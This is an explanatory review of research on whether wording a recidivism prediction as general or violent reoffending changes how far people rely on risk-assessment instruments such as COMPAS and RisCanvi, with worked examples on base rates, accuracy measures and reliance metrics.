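# How the wording of recidivism outcomes changes reliance on risk-assessment advice

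## General and violent reoffending as predicted outcomes

A risk-assessment instrument is a scoring method, usually statistical, that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. Judges, probation officers and prison staff use these instruments to help decide whom to release before trial, whom to supervise closely and whom to let out early. The user receives the advice as a number, a category such as "high risk", or a yes/no prediction, and is free to disregard it.

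Risk-assessment instruments differ in the event they predict. General recidivism is any new offence within a set period. Violent recidivism is a new violent offence within the same period, so it is a subset of general recidivism and much rarer. The outcome wording is the phrase that identifies which of these the advice refers to, such as "risk of a new crime" or "risk of a new violent crime". Adding "violent" changes what the risk estimate means, but whether it also changes how far people follow the estimate is an empirical question.

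### Two scales in one instrument

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), developed by the American company Northpointe (now equivant), gives each person separate scores for general and violent reoffending. According to the company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the general scale predicts a new misdemeanour or felony (a lesser or a more serious crime) within two years of the assessment. It uses mainly criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The violent scale predicts new "person offences" (crimes against people) from five inputs: history of violence, history of failing supervision, trouble with school and work, current age, and age at first arrest. The software multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

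History of violence is only one of the five inputs to the violent recidivism score, so some scores look wrong at first. The guide describes a 51-year-old man with five earlier arrests for offenses such as assault, domestic violence and weapons. He is in the top tenth of offenders for history of violence but scores only 3 out of 10 for violent recidivism, largely because of his age and because he was first arrested at 33. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest can score high without any arrest for violence. Most people estimating the chance of violence would presumably start with whether the person has been violent before, so asking about violent reoffending may lead them to disagree with the score in a way that asking about general reoffending does not.

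The scores are deciles, which rank a person against a comparison group of offenders. A 4 means that about 30% of the group look less risky and about 60% look more risky. On both scales, 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 for general recidivism and an 8 for violent recidivism therefore give a person the same rank, but the probabilities behind them can differ widely, and a user who sees only the word "high" can't tell. In the Florida data that Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) used in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the base rate, the share of a group in which the outcome occurs, was about 48% for any new crime and 11% for violent crime.

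Agencies also adapt the outcomes to their own needs. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) lists a Violent Felony Offense scale, which, judging by its name, excludes the violent misdemeanours that Northpointe's original scale included. In 2012, New York's state criminal justice agency, DCJS, reminded probation staff that the general scale estimates the risk of any rearrest, not of a specific offence. The scale had substantially overestimated rearrest among people with traffic-law cases. Other instruments also separate the outcomes, including RisCanvi, from the Catalan prison system, and the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial instrument that marks violence with a yes/no flag.

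### What counts as reoffending

Nobody observes reoffending directly. Researchers count official records, and the answer depends heavily on which record they pick. Durose, Cooper and Snyder (2014), in *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, followed some 400,000 former American prisoners for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics. Some of the measures cover fewer than the 30 states, but the spread is plain enough:

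| Record within five years of release | Share of former prisoners |
|---|---|
| Arrest for any offence | 76.6% |
| Conviction | 55.4% |
| New sentence to jail or prison | 44.9% |
| New sentence to prison | 28.2% |
| Return to prison, including for broken release conditions | 55.1% |
| Arrest for a violent offence | 28.6% |

An arrest requires only a police officer's suspicion, so the arrest figure includes people who were never convicted. A conviction requires more than suspicion, so counting convictions misses crimes that prosecutors dropped or could not prove. Imprisonment depends on how harshly judges sentence. The return-to-prison figure is almost double the figure for new prison sentences because it also counts people sent back for reasons such as failing a drug test or missing a parole appointment. For prisoners released in 2012, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners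 Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) gives somewhat lower five-year figures, 71% for arrest and 46% for return to prison.

The rate of new prison sentences for any crime is about the same as the rate of arrests for a violent crime, with both near 28%. The choice of record can therefore change the base rate as much as the choice of outcome does, and a phrase like "risk of reoffending" doesn't specify either.

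The general outcome also combines very different offences. Over the five years, police arrested 58% of the former prisoners for a public order offence, a category that includes drunkenness, disorderly conduct, failure to appear in court and breaches of probation or parole. The violent outcome is more uniform, since most of the people in it had an arrest for assault. People also rank differently on the two outcomes. Durose and colleagues report that those who had served time for a property crime were more likely than those who had served time for violence to be rearrested for any offence (roughly 82% against 71%), but less likely to be rearrested for a violent one (28.5% against 33.1%).

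Better record-keeping also seems to affect the two outcomes differently. The bureau compared prisoners released in 1994 with those released in 2005, adjusting for differences between the groups. The share with any new arrest within three years rose from 66.9% to 71.6%, while the share with a violent arrest barely changed, from 21.3% to 21.8%. One likely reason is that police had begun to report more minor offences to the central files, though the bureau could not measure how much of the rise this explains. Arrests for violence are therefore the steadier measure, but they also miss offences. *Development and Validation of a Prediction Tool for Reoffending Risk*, a Swedish study of domestic violence, reports that 7.6% of people reoffended according to police data, but describes this figure as too low, partly because most victims never go to the police. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023),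 a book chapter on human oversight of such tools, makes the same criticism of crime reports, arrests and convictions in general.

### How well instruments predict violence

The usual measure of an instrument's accuracy is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended got a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* reports AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74 for the two scales, across several states and measures of reoffending. Most of these values come from the company's own studies.

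*Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026), a rather discouraging survey from Oxford, searched the literature up to September 2025 and found 38 studies describing 40 models. It included only "black-box" models, whose inner workings a user cannot readily follow, so it leaves out the older regression-based instruments. Sixteen of the 40 models had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.80. The AUCs reported for models of violent recidivism sound respectable, ranging from 0.71 to 0.85.

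Nearly all of those figures come from the same data used to build the models. Only one study of violent recidivism tested its models on people from a different place. There the AUC of the six-month model fell from 0.85 to 0.69, and that of the two-year model fell from 0.78 to 0.68. Many of the other models were built from very little data. One used 37 variables and had 46 recorded outcomes. Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in 31 of the 38 studies and recommend none of the models for use. It would be unwise to expect an instrument in a new setting to rank a violent reoffender above a non-reoffender much more often than seven times in ten.

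The AUC does not show how often a prediction of violence comes true, which matters to users. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with two years of Florida records and found that predictions of recidivism were right 61% of the time and predictions of violent recidivism only 20% of the time (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). Much of such a gap can arise because violent reoffending is rarer, even if an instrument separates future offenders from others equally well for both outcomes. For example, an instrument might flag half of those who will offend and a fifth of those who will not, whichever outcome it predicts. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 48%, it would flag 240 future offenders and 104 others, and be right about 70% of those it flags. With a base rate of 11%, it would flag 55 future offenders and 178 others,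 and be right about 24% of them.

A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for an offence, 0 for none), so lower is better. A prediction of 80% contributes 0.04 if the person reoffends and 0.64 if not. If an instrument's predictions were double everyone's true risk, the ranking and hence the AUC would stay the same, but the Brier score would get worse. The score also depends on the base rate. Assigning everyone the base rate gives a Brier score of about 0.25 when that rate is 48%, as for crime in general, and about 0.10 when it is 11%, as for violent crime, though neither set of predictions distinguishes between individuals. A lower Brier score for violent crime is therefore not evidence of better prediction until each score is compared with its own baseline.

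### Reliance and its measures

Reliance is how far a person's prediction or decision moves towards the advice. To see any movement, an experimenter needs the person's answer from before the advice as well as the one after it. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which people revise their first answer. It works for yes/no answers but treats a nudge and a complete change of mind alike. Where the answers are numbers, a finer measure is the weight of advice:

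weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a participant first puts the risk at 30%, then sees an instrument's estimate of 50% and settles on 35%. The weight of advice is (35 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.25, meaning the participant moved a quarter of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. If the advice had been only ten points away, the same five-point shift would have given a weight of 0.5. This complicates comparisons between outcome wordings, because estimates for a rare event should be lower and closer together. When the advice is a category without a number, the formula can't be used.

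Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance more narrowly, as the probability that a person follows the machine's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. When the two agree, following the advice looks the same as ignoring it, so only disagreements are informative. Experiments on violent crime could produce few disagreements, because the participant and the instrument may both predict no violence for nearly everyone.

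Their framework also separates how much people rely on the instrument from whether that reliance is wise. It defines over-reliance as following the instrument more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information would. That rational rate may differ between the two outcomes. If the instrument predicts both about equally well, someone who is decent at predicting crime in general but poor at predicting violence should rely on it more for violence. Comparing reliance between the wordings therefore can't by itself show whether people rely on the instrument appropriately.

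### Predicting and deciding

In some experiments, participants estimate how likely a person is to reoffend (a prediction task), while in others they decide what to do, such as whether to release or detain the person (a decision task).

In a prediction task, the outcome wording should change only the estimated probability. A violent crime is less likely than a crime of any kind, so its estimate should be lower. How terrible the crime would be has no bearing on how likely it is. People may still rely more on the advice for one outcome, but they should do so only because they think it is more informative for that outcome.

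In a decision task, the harm of the predicted event also matters. According to *Code is law* (Engel, Linhardt and Schubert, 2024), Northpointe holds that its software only assesses the risk, general or violent, and leaves the conclusion to the judge. Engel and colleagues calculated what would have happened to 1,440 Florida defendants if judges had jailed everyone at or above a given risk decile. With a cutoff of 4, judges would have jailed 577 people who did not go on to reoffend and released 73 who did. With a cutoff of 7, they would have jailed 239 such people and released 275. Which cutoff is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, and that in turn depends on what the released people would do.

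A prediction of general reoffending can hide a large difference in the risk of violence, as an invented example shows. Two defendants each have a 48% risk of committing any new crime if released, but the first has a 5% risk of committing a violent crime and the second a 20% risk. Suppose a violent crime causes 10 units of harm, any other crime causes 1, and detention causes 1 but prevents the crime.

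| | Violent crime | Other crime only | Expected harm on release | Harm of detention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 5% | 43% | 0.05 × 10 + 0.43 × 1 = 0.93 | 1 |
| Second defendant | 20% | 28% | 0.20 × 10 + 0.28 × 1 = 2.28 | 1 |

The judge should release the first and detain the second. A judge who has only the general score sees 48% for both and has no basis for treating them differently. A third defendant might have a 70% risk of any new crime but only a 2% risk of a violent one. The expected harm is 0.02 × 10 + 0.68 × 1 = 0.88, so the judge should release this person too, despite the highest general score of the three.

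The costs in this example are made up. Engel and colleagues point out that there is no agreed price for life, limb or a wrongful detention, and that some moral views forbid trading a victim's safety against a defendant's liberty. But the example does not depend on setting the cost of violence at exactly 10. If the other two costs stay fixed, the first two defendants deserve different treatment for any cost of violence between 3.6 and 11.4. Below that range the judge should release both, and above it the judge should detain both. A judge who refuses to assign numbers will still probably think that a stabbing is worse than a shoplifting, and will want to know which one the instrument is predicting.

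Violent wording could make real users rely more on the instrument. A judge who releases someone against a prediction of violence may be blamed if that person then harms someone, and following the instrument offers some protection from that blame. Part of this caution would be reasonable in a decision task, but in a prediction task it would mean that users' dread of violence was affecting their estimate of its likelihood.

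Wording the outcome as violent reoffending could equally lower reliance. Violence is rare, and most people flagged for it will never commit it. A user who senses this may not believe the forecast, especially when the score seems inconsistent with the person's record.

Reliance could also stay the same. Attentive users might judge the instrument equally trustworthy on both outcomes and rightly give its advice the same weight. Inattentive users might read the number and hardly notice which outcome it refers to. Both groups could show the same weight of advice in a prediction task. In a decision task, however, inattention would do harm, because a 20% risk of violence would seem less worrying than a 48% risk of any crime.

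## How laypeople predict any arrest and violent arrest without advice

Without advice, laypeople predict far more arrests for violence than happen, even when researchers tell them the true rate. The main evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who repeated an earlier experiment on crime in general and extended it to violent crime.

### The experiment by Dressel and Farid

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and number of earlier offences. After each one, the participant predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and immediately learned whether the prediction was right.

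The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. Pooling the participants' answers raised their accuracy to 67%, which was not statistically different from that of COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The article also contrasts the seven facts that participants saw with the 137 variables in COMPAS. The company equivant objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and play no part in predicting risk, which may well be true but does not change the accuracy figures.

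Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained little beyond the most predictive facts, and constant feedback let participants learn as they went. Roughly half the defendants reoffended, so participants did not have to predict a rare outcome.

### The same defendants, two outcomes

Lin and colleagues ran four experiments with 645 Mechanical Turk participants, each of whom judged 50 people. Two of the experiments used the 1,000 Florida defendants from Dressel and Farid's study. Participants in one predicted arrest for any new crime within two years, and participants in the other predicted arrest for a new violent crime. The descriptions gave age, gender, current charge and number of past arrests. Participants predicting violence could therefore learn about a defendant's history of violence only from the current charge.

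Participants gave each answer as a probability, choosing first one of six bands, from 1–16% up to 84–99%, and then one of five values within that band. The scale left out 50%, so Lin and colleagues could count every estimate above the midpoint as a prediction of arrest. They paid each participant $1 plus a bonus of up to $5 based on the Brier score, under which people earn most by reporting what they believe. They repeatedly told all participants the base rate. Within each experiment, they randomly assigned participants to receive either feedback after each answer or no feedback.

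| Share of correct predictions | Any arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants with feedback, last 10 answers | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' own regression model | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no arrest" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

Without feedback, participants were about equally accurate on both outcomes. But a score of 60% is much worse for violent arrest, because predicting "no arrest" for every defendant would have scored 89%. COMPAS and the regression model only equalled that. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) warn against relying on accuracy because, if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. The AUC depends only on how well the predictions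 rank people. Participants without feedback still had a lower AUC than COMPAS, but with so few facts available the gap was small, and their main failing was in the level of their estimates.

The accuracy figure also limits how often participants could have predicted violent arrest. Suppose the police later arrest 11 of 100 defendants for a violent crime. An accuracy of 60% means 40 mistakes. If participants missed all 11, the other 29 mistakes were false alarms, so they predicted 29 violent arrests. If they caught all 11, all 40 mistakes were false alarms, so they predicted 51. If they did at least as well as someone guessing at random, they predicted between 37 and 51 violent arrests, more than three times the true number.

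By the last ten cases, participants who received feedback were making about 17 mistakes per 100 defendants. The same reasoning implies that they predicted violent arrest for between 8 and 28 of every 100, which may still be too many but is far fewer than the group without feedback predicted.

### Base-rate neglect

Lin and colleagues attribute the overprediction to base-rate neglect, the tendency to focus on the details of a case and give too little weight to how common the outcome is. Suppose participants predict arrest for everyone who seems high-risk from their description, such as a young man with several past arrests. Suppose also that, for both any arrest and violent arrest, 65% of the people who will have the outcome seem high-risk, as do 40% of those who won't.

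| Among 100 defendants | Any arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that happen | 48 | 11 |
| Correct predictions of arrest | 31 | 7 |
| False alarms | 21 | 36 |
| Correct predictions of no arrest | 31 | 53 |
| Total correct | 62 | 60 |

For any arrest, 31 of the 52 people who fit the description (60%) are later arrested, so predicting arrest is reasonable. For violent arrest, 7 of 43 (about 16%) are, so the same description should lead to a prediction of no violent arrest. Someone who neglects the base rate keeps predicting arrest because the defendant looks just as much like an offender as before.

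The 65% and 40% are invented, but they reproduce both accuracy figures for participants without feedback. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore what one would expect if people had answered the question about violence exactly as they answered the one about crime in general. The results don't prove that they did, because participants who predicted fewer arrests for violence but were worse at picking out the right people could also have scored 60%.

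Participants also overestimated risk in the other two experiments, where the outcomes were not specifically violent, which counts against fear of violence as the explanation for the overprediction. The people they judged had been assessed with the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory–Revised), a widely used risk-assessment instrument. In one group, 29% were rearrested for any offence. In the other, a group of probationers, 9% went back to prison or jail. The rarity of an outcome seems to be enough to produce the error, although fear of violence could add to it.

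In the LSI-R experiments, some participants read about ten further risk factors, such as employment and drug use, but their accuracy barely changed. Among the probationers, the half that these participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who were later locked up again, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R included 74%, and the riskiest half according to the regression model included 80%.

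The answer scale may have contributed to the overprediction. With a base rate of 11%, the right estimate for an average defendant lies in the lowest of the six bands, labelled "almost certainly NOT arrested". Participants who found a defendant slightly worrying might have been reluctant to choose that label, and the next band began above the base rate. But an answer counted as a prediction of violent arrest only if it was past the midpoint of the scale, so the labels are unlikely to explain the whole error.

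To explain why feedback helped when the stated base rate did not, Lin and colleagues point to earlier research in which people took base rates into account after experiencing them case by case. A participant who repeatedly predicts violence and is wrong learns to predict it less often. This does not necessarily make participants better at telling which defendants are dangerous, a skill Lin and colleagues expect to be harder to improve. Judges rarely get such feedback, since they may never learn what happened to the people they released. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could have judges record their risk estimates and later show them the outcomes.

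Farid told Science News in *AI can predict which criminals may break laws again better than humans* that he was not surprised algorithms did better than people under these conditions. He doubted that either people or algorithms predict crime well enough for their forecasts to determine who goes free.

### Yes/no answers and probabilities

Lin and colleagues treated any estimate above 50% as a "yes" and any below it as a "no". Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) that people do not reliably answer that way. Their 531 Mechanical Turk participants each assessed 40 offenders drawn from Pennsylvania court records. For each offender, participants used a slider to estimate the likelihood of rearrest within three years, then answered yes or no to whether the rearrest had happened. The bonus rewarded accuracy on both questions,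 so the most profitable strategy was to answer "yes" when the likelihood was above 50% and "no" when it was below.

The true rearrest rate was 42%. Participants' estimates averaged 50%, yet they answered "yes" for 59% of the offenders. When they had put the likelihood below 50%, they still answered "yes" 26% of the time. When they had put it above 50%, they answered "no" only 9% of the time. About a third of participants always gave answers that matched their estimates, and most of the rest did not consistently use any other cutoff.

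Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor numeracy and haste. Participants may also have thought it worse to miss a reoffender than to raise a false alarm, even though the bonus treated both mistakes alike. The strength of that preference could depend on how the outcome is worded. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether the threshold for counting someone as high risk should be lower for violent crimes, and regard the choice of threshold as a value judgement. A participant who favours a lower threshold for violence might answer "yes" to a 30% chance of violence but "no" to a 30% chance of any crime. An experiment with only yes/no questions would then record a difference between the outcomes even though the participant considered them equally likely.

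Asking for a yes/no answer instead of a probability can also change how accurate people appear. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, participants' direct yes/no answers were 58% accurate, and converting their probabilities to yes/no answers at a 50% cutoff gave 59%. But the direct answers wrongly predicted rearrest for 49% of the people who were not rearrested, compared with 41% for the converted probabilities. They missed 32% of those who were rearrested, compared with 40%. These differences nearly cancel out at the base rate of 42%. If the same error rates held at a base rate of 11%, accuracy would be about 59% for the converted probabilities but only 53% for the direct answers. Lin and colleagues' participants might therefore have done even worse on violence if they had answered yes or no directly.

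The gap between percentage estimates and yes/no answers is even wider for reliance. After 14 practice cases with feedback, Fogliato and colleagues showed participants a statistical instrument's percentage estimate for each of the next 25 offenders. About half the participants gave both kinds of answer before seeing this advice and again afterwards. Their percentage estimates moved, on average, 37% of the way towards the instrument's (a weight of advice of 0.37). Yet they changed only 10% of their yes/no answers, and not always in the instrument's direction. Their agreement with the instrument's prediction, taking 50% as the cutoff, rose only from 62% to 65%. Someone who saw only the yes/no answers could easily conclude that the advice had hardly mattered. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that participants might have switched more often if the instrument had also displayed a yes or no.

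Yes/no questions can show whether advice moves someone's estimate across a threshold, but they miss large changes that stay on one side of it. This problem is likely to be worse when the outcome is rare. If advice lowers someone's estimate of violent arrest from 40% to 15%, a yes/no answer consistent with those estimates would be "no" both times.

### Anchoring and the direction of the advice

The remaining participants saw the instrument's estimate alongside the offender's description before giving any answer. Their estimates differed from the instrument's by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 13 for the revised estimates of participants who had answered first. Fogliato and colleagues had expected the participants who saw the estimate from the start to be closer to it because of anchoring, a bias in which people start from a given number and adjust too little. In both groups,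 about 35% of the yes/no answers disagreed with the instrument.

People who answered before seeing the advice moved far towards it, so the absence of anchoring does not mean that people ignored the advice. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who had already given their own answer felt freer to accept help, while those who saw the advice at once wanted to show that they were not just copying it. This explanation is speculative, but the result makes reliance harder to measure, because asking for a first answer, as the weight-of-advice measure requires, may itself make people rely on the advice more.

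Participants also gave more weight to advice that was higher than their first estimate. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the instrument's estimate was higher and 0.33 when it was lower. The difference was larger for yes/no answers. Participants whose answer differed from the instrument's prediction switched to that prediction half the time when it was "rearrest", but only 15% of the time when it was "no rearrest".

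This asymmetry could affect any comparison between general and violent recidivism. People who overestimate violence will mostly receive advice lower than their own estimates, which Fogliato and colleagues' participants resisted more. They might then appear to rely less on advice about violence, even if the word "violent" had no effect on their trust in the instrument. The comparison would need to account for both the size and the direction of the gap between estimate and advice.

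### Separating the wording from the base rate

When Lin and colleagues replaced any arrest with violent arrest, they changed the prediction problem as well as the wording. The true base rate and the rate they gave participants both fell from 48% to 11%. The correct answers also changed, and so did the feedback based on them. The results therefore cannot isolate the effect of the word "violent".

There are also two smaller weaknesses. Participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or not, but they were not randomly assigned to an outcome, because each outcome was studied in a separate experiment with different participants. The groups were also small, and the 2,400 predictions of violent arrest without feedback came from 48 people.

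The study does not measure reliance either, because no participant saw a COMPAS score before answering. Fogliato and colleagues measured reliance, but only for rearrest in general. Their participants spent a median of ten seconds on each assessment, so some could overlook a one-word change in the question.

Predictions also don't show what people would decide. In the Pennsylvania records, judges incarcerated 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the rearrest rates were almost the same, at 47% and 45%. Participants predicted rearrest for 66% of the felony group and 59% of the misdemeanour group. The seriousness of the current charge affected the judges' decisions much more than it affected the participants' predictions. The seriousness of the predicted crime might work in the same way, and a prediction task would then miss much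 of the effect of violent wording on judges.

To isolate the effect of wording, a study would have to show people the same case and the same advice and change only the name of the outcome. This is hard to do honestly with percentages. A defendant with a 40% risk of any new crime will usually have a much lower risk of a violent one, so showing 40% for both outcomes would usually misstate at least one of the risks. Showing the correct figure for each outcome would change the advice as well as the wording. A category such as "high risk" can stay the same under both wordings, but participants would have to guess the probability behind it, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that they would guess too high for violence.

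## The RisCanvi experiment: asking about a new crime or a new violent crime

Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, came close to this design. They gave people in Catalonia advice from one statistical model, but asked some about a new crime and others about a new violent crime. The advice improved accuracy nearly equally under both wordings. This is the most direct test of outcome wording so far, although the study was mainly about who receives the advice and on what scale.

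### RisCanvi and the model behind the advice

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi for more than 15 years. Staff rate each prisoner on 43 items, using records and interviews, and the software estimates the risk of violent recidivism, violence inside prison, self-injury and breaches of prison permits. A team of professionals then reaches its own conclusion. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), these evaluations inform parole rulings, changes to sentence conditions and rehabilitation planning.

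The estimate of violent recidivism uses 23 of the 43 items. In the original version, experts chose each item's weight as a whole number between −3 and 3. Portela and colleagues replaced these weights with a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best fit past cases and converts the weighted total into a probability. They fitted it to data on 597 released prisoners, using the 23 items plus age, gender and nationality. The regression reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the original.

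Some of the fitted weights would surprise a user. In the model, a history of violence roughly doubles the odds of violent recidivism, raising a 20% risk to about 35%, but a violent current offence roughly halves the odds, which brings the 35% back to 20%. The experts had given both items the maximum weight of +3. Odd results like this are common when a model has few cases and many overlapping items, so they are poor evidence that violent offenders are safer.

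Participants seem to have thought more like the experts. When Portela and colleagues asked which items had mattered most, online participants named a history of violence most often, followed by a violent current offence. If the current offence was violent, their instincts could easily conflict with the advice. Asking about violence might have sharpened that conflict, so there was a real chance that the wording would matter.

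The university's ethics board advised against showing participants any real prisoner's data, so Portela and colleagues mixed the features of similar prisoners to make 90 artificial cases. They used three for practice, telling participants the outcome after each one, and 11 for the test. Three of the 11 were reoffenders, close to the rate in Catalonia. They deliberately included cases that people or the model tended to get wrong. The first round had too many of these, and the model's AUC on the chosen cases was only 0.61. Swapping two cases raised the model's AUC to 0.75, about the same as its overall AUC.

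### The procedure and the two questions

The online participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and all lived in Catalonia. They earned £7.50 an hour, plus £1 if their own AUC was above 0.7. For each case, they read the 23 items, estimated the risk, picked the three items they considered most important and rated their confidence. A small control group then went on to the next case. Everyone else saw a second screen with the model's estimate beside their own and could revise their answer.

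Some participants used an absolute scale from 0% to 100%, which expressed the probability of reoffending. Others used a relative scale from 0 to 10, which compared the person's risk with that of other prisoners. Both scales also had five labelled categories.

In rounds 1 and 2, the question was how likely the person was to be "arrested for committing a new crime" within two years. In round 3, it was how likely the person was to be "incarcerated for committing a new violent crime" in that time. The first screen in round 3 also explained the difference between general and violent recidivism, and every case screen mentioned violence.

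Portela and colleagues repeated the comparison with specialists. They tested 54 people under the general wording: 25 data scientists or data science students, 25 professionals recruited through the Catalan Justice Department and four criminology students. Another 14 professionals from the department answered under the violent wording.

### Accuracy before and after the advice

| Participants and scale | Wording | People | AUC before advice | AUC after advice | Gain |
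|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, absolute | New crime (round 2) | 66 | 0.582 | 0.665 | 0.083 |
| Online, absolute | New violent crime (round 3) | 66 | 0.590 | 0.669 | 0.079 |
| Online, relative | New crime (round 2) | 63 | 0.606 | 0.622 | 0.016 |
| Online, relative | New violent crime (round 3) | 65 | 0.636 | 0.655 | 0.019 |
| Professionals, absolute | New crime | 25 across both scales | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.137 |
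| Professionals, absolute | New violent crime | 6 | 0.549 | 0.701 | 0.152 |
| Professionals, relative | New crime | 25 across both scales | 0.637 | 0.673 | 0.036 |
| Professionals, relative | New violent crime | 8 | 0.562 | 0.594 | 0.032 |

Among online participants, the violent wording changed the gain from advice by −0.004 on the absolute scale and +0.003 on the relative scale. Three reoffenders and eight non-reoffenders form 24 pairs with one of each, so a gain of 0.083 means that the average participant ranked two more pairs correctly after the advice. The 0.004 difference between the wordings equals about a tenth of a pair.

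For professionals, the corresponding differences are +0.015 and −0.004. The six professionals who used the absolute scale under the violent wording judged 144 pairs in total, and the advice raised the number they ranked correctly from 79 to 101. If they had gained only as much as the professionals under the general wording, the increase would have been about 20 instead of 22.

Before the advice, professionals were less accurate under the violent wording, by 0.087 on the absolute scale and 0.075 on the relative one. Portela and colleagues attribute the professionals' low scores to noise in a very small sample. Online participants started out slightly more accurate under the violent wording, which also gives reason to doubt that the question about violence was harder for the professionals.

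The gains look smaller when compared with the control groups, which had an AUC of 0.652 in round 2 and 0.654 in round 3 without any advice. That was much better than the first estimates of people who were about to receive advice on the absolute scale. Portela and colleagues suggest that people put less effort into a first answer when they expect help. Some of the gain may therefore come from effort that participants had held back. Compared with the controls, advice on the absolute scale improved accuracy by only 0.013 under the general wording and 0.015 under the violent wording. Each control group had just 17 people, so neither figure is precise, but again there is no sign that the wording mattered.

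### Other signs of reliance

The share of answers that people revised would measure reliance more directly. Online participants revised their estimate in about 26% of cases (27% on the absolute scale and 25% on the relative one), specialists in crime and prisons in 37%, and data scientists in 13%. However, these rates seem to cover only the general wording. An earlier version of the paper, *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022), contains the same figures but does not include round 3. The 2024 version has no separate rates for the violent wording.

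The paper plots how far participants' estimates were from the model's, from the first test case to the last. As the test went on, participants' first estimates, made before they saw the model's advice on that case, moved closer to the model's. According to the accompanying text, online participants in round 2 and the 54 specialists under the general wording hardly changed their estimates in the last three cases. The professionals under the violent wording still did, as did one other group. That group is also labelled "R2", probably a mistake for round 3, since round 2 is already listed among the groups that hardly changed their estimates.

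If that reading is right, people were still moving towards the advice late in the test under the violent wording, but not under the general one. This would be the paper's best hint that wording affects reliance, but it is too uncertain to count for much. The 2022 version instead reports that the 54 specialists did keep revising in the last three cases. If so, late revisions also occurred under the general wording, at least among specialists. Portela and colleagues also suspect that the professionals under the violent wording were losing concentration by the end.

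Before and after the test, participants also rated how much of the risk assessment they would leave to a computer, from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it).

| Participants and scale | Wording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, absolute | New crime | 2.61 | 2.48 |
| Online, absolute | New violent crime | 2.55 | 2.30 |
| Online, relative | New crime | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Online, relative | New violent crime | 2.53 | 2.60 |
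| All 54 specialists, absolute | New crime | 2.75 | 2.68 |
| Professionals, absolute | New violent crime | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| All 54 specialists, relative | New crime | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Professionals, relative | New violent crime | 3.00 | 3.50 |

Online participants' support for automation fell more under the violent wording on the absolute scale, but fell only under the general wording on the relative scale. If the word "violent" had a real effect, the direction probably wouldn't depend on the scale. The professionals asked about violence became more favourable to automation, while most other groups became less so. This contrast is weak evidence of a wording effect, because the increases add up to about six steps on the scale among 14 people, and the comparison groups include data scientists and students.

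Portela and colleagues report a clear difference between rounds 2 and 3 only in confidence. Before seeing the advice, online participants on the relative scale rated their confidence at 3.90 out of 5 under the general wording and 3.75 under the violent wording, a difference significant at the 0.001 level. This could matter for reliance because less confident people might follow advice more. However, a gap that small between groups of 63 and 65 people would not normally be significant. The test probably treated each person's 11 ratings as if they came from 11 different people, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

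Round 1 also tested explanations, but only under the general wording. One group saw the model's advice as a category, and another also saw a number and the main factors behind the prediction. The AUC rose from 0.598 to 0.621 in the group with categories alone and from 0.576 to 0.607 in the group with the extra information. The gain was slightly larger with the extra information, but the final AUC was slightly lower. Since participants saw the number and the factors together, the effect of each is unknown. It is also unknown whether explanations work differently under the violent-crime wording, because round 3 had no matching group.

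### What the professionals said

Portela and colleagues then held focus groups with 13 of the specialists: three data scientists, four criminology students and six Justice Department staff. None of the nine prepared questions was about the difference between general and violent recidivism, but some of the answers are relevant to it.

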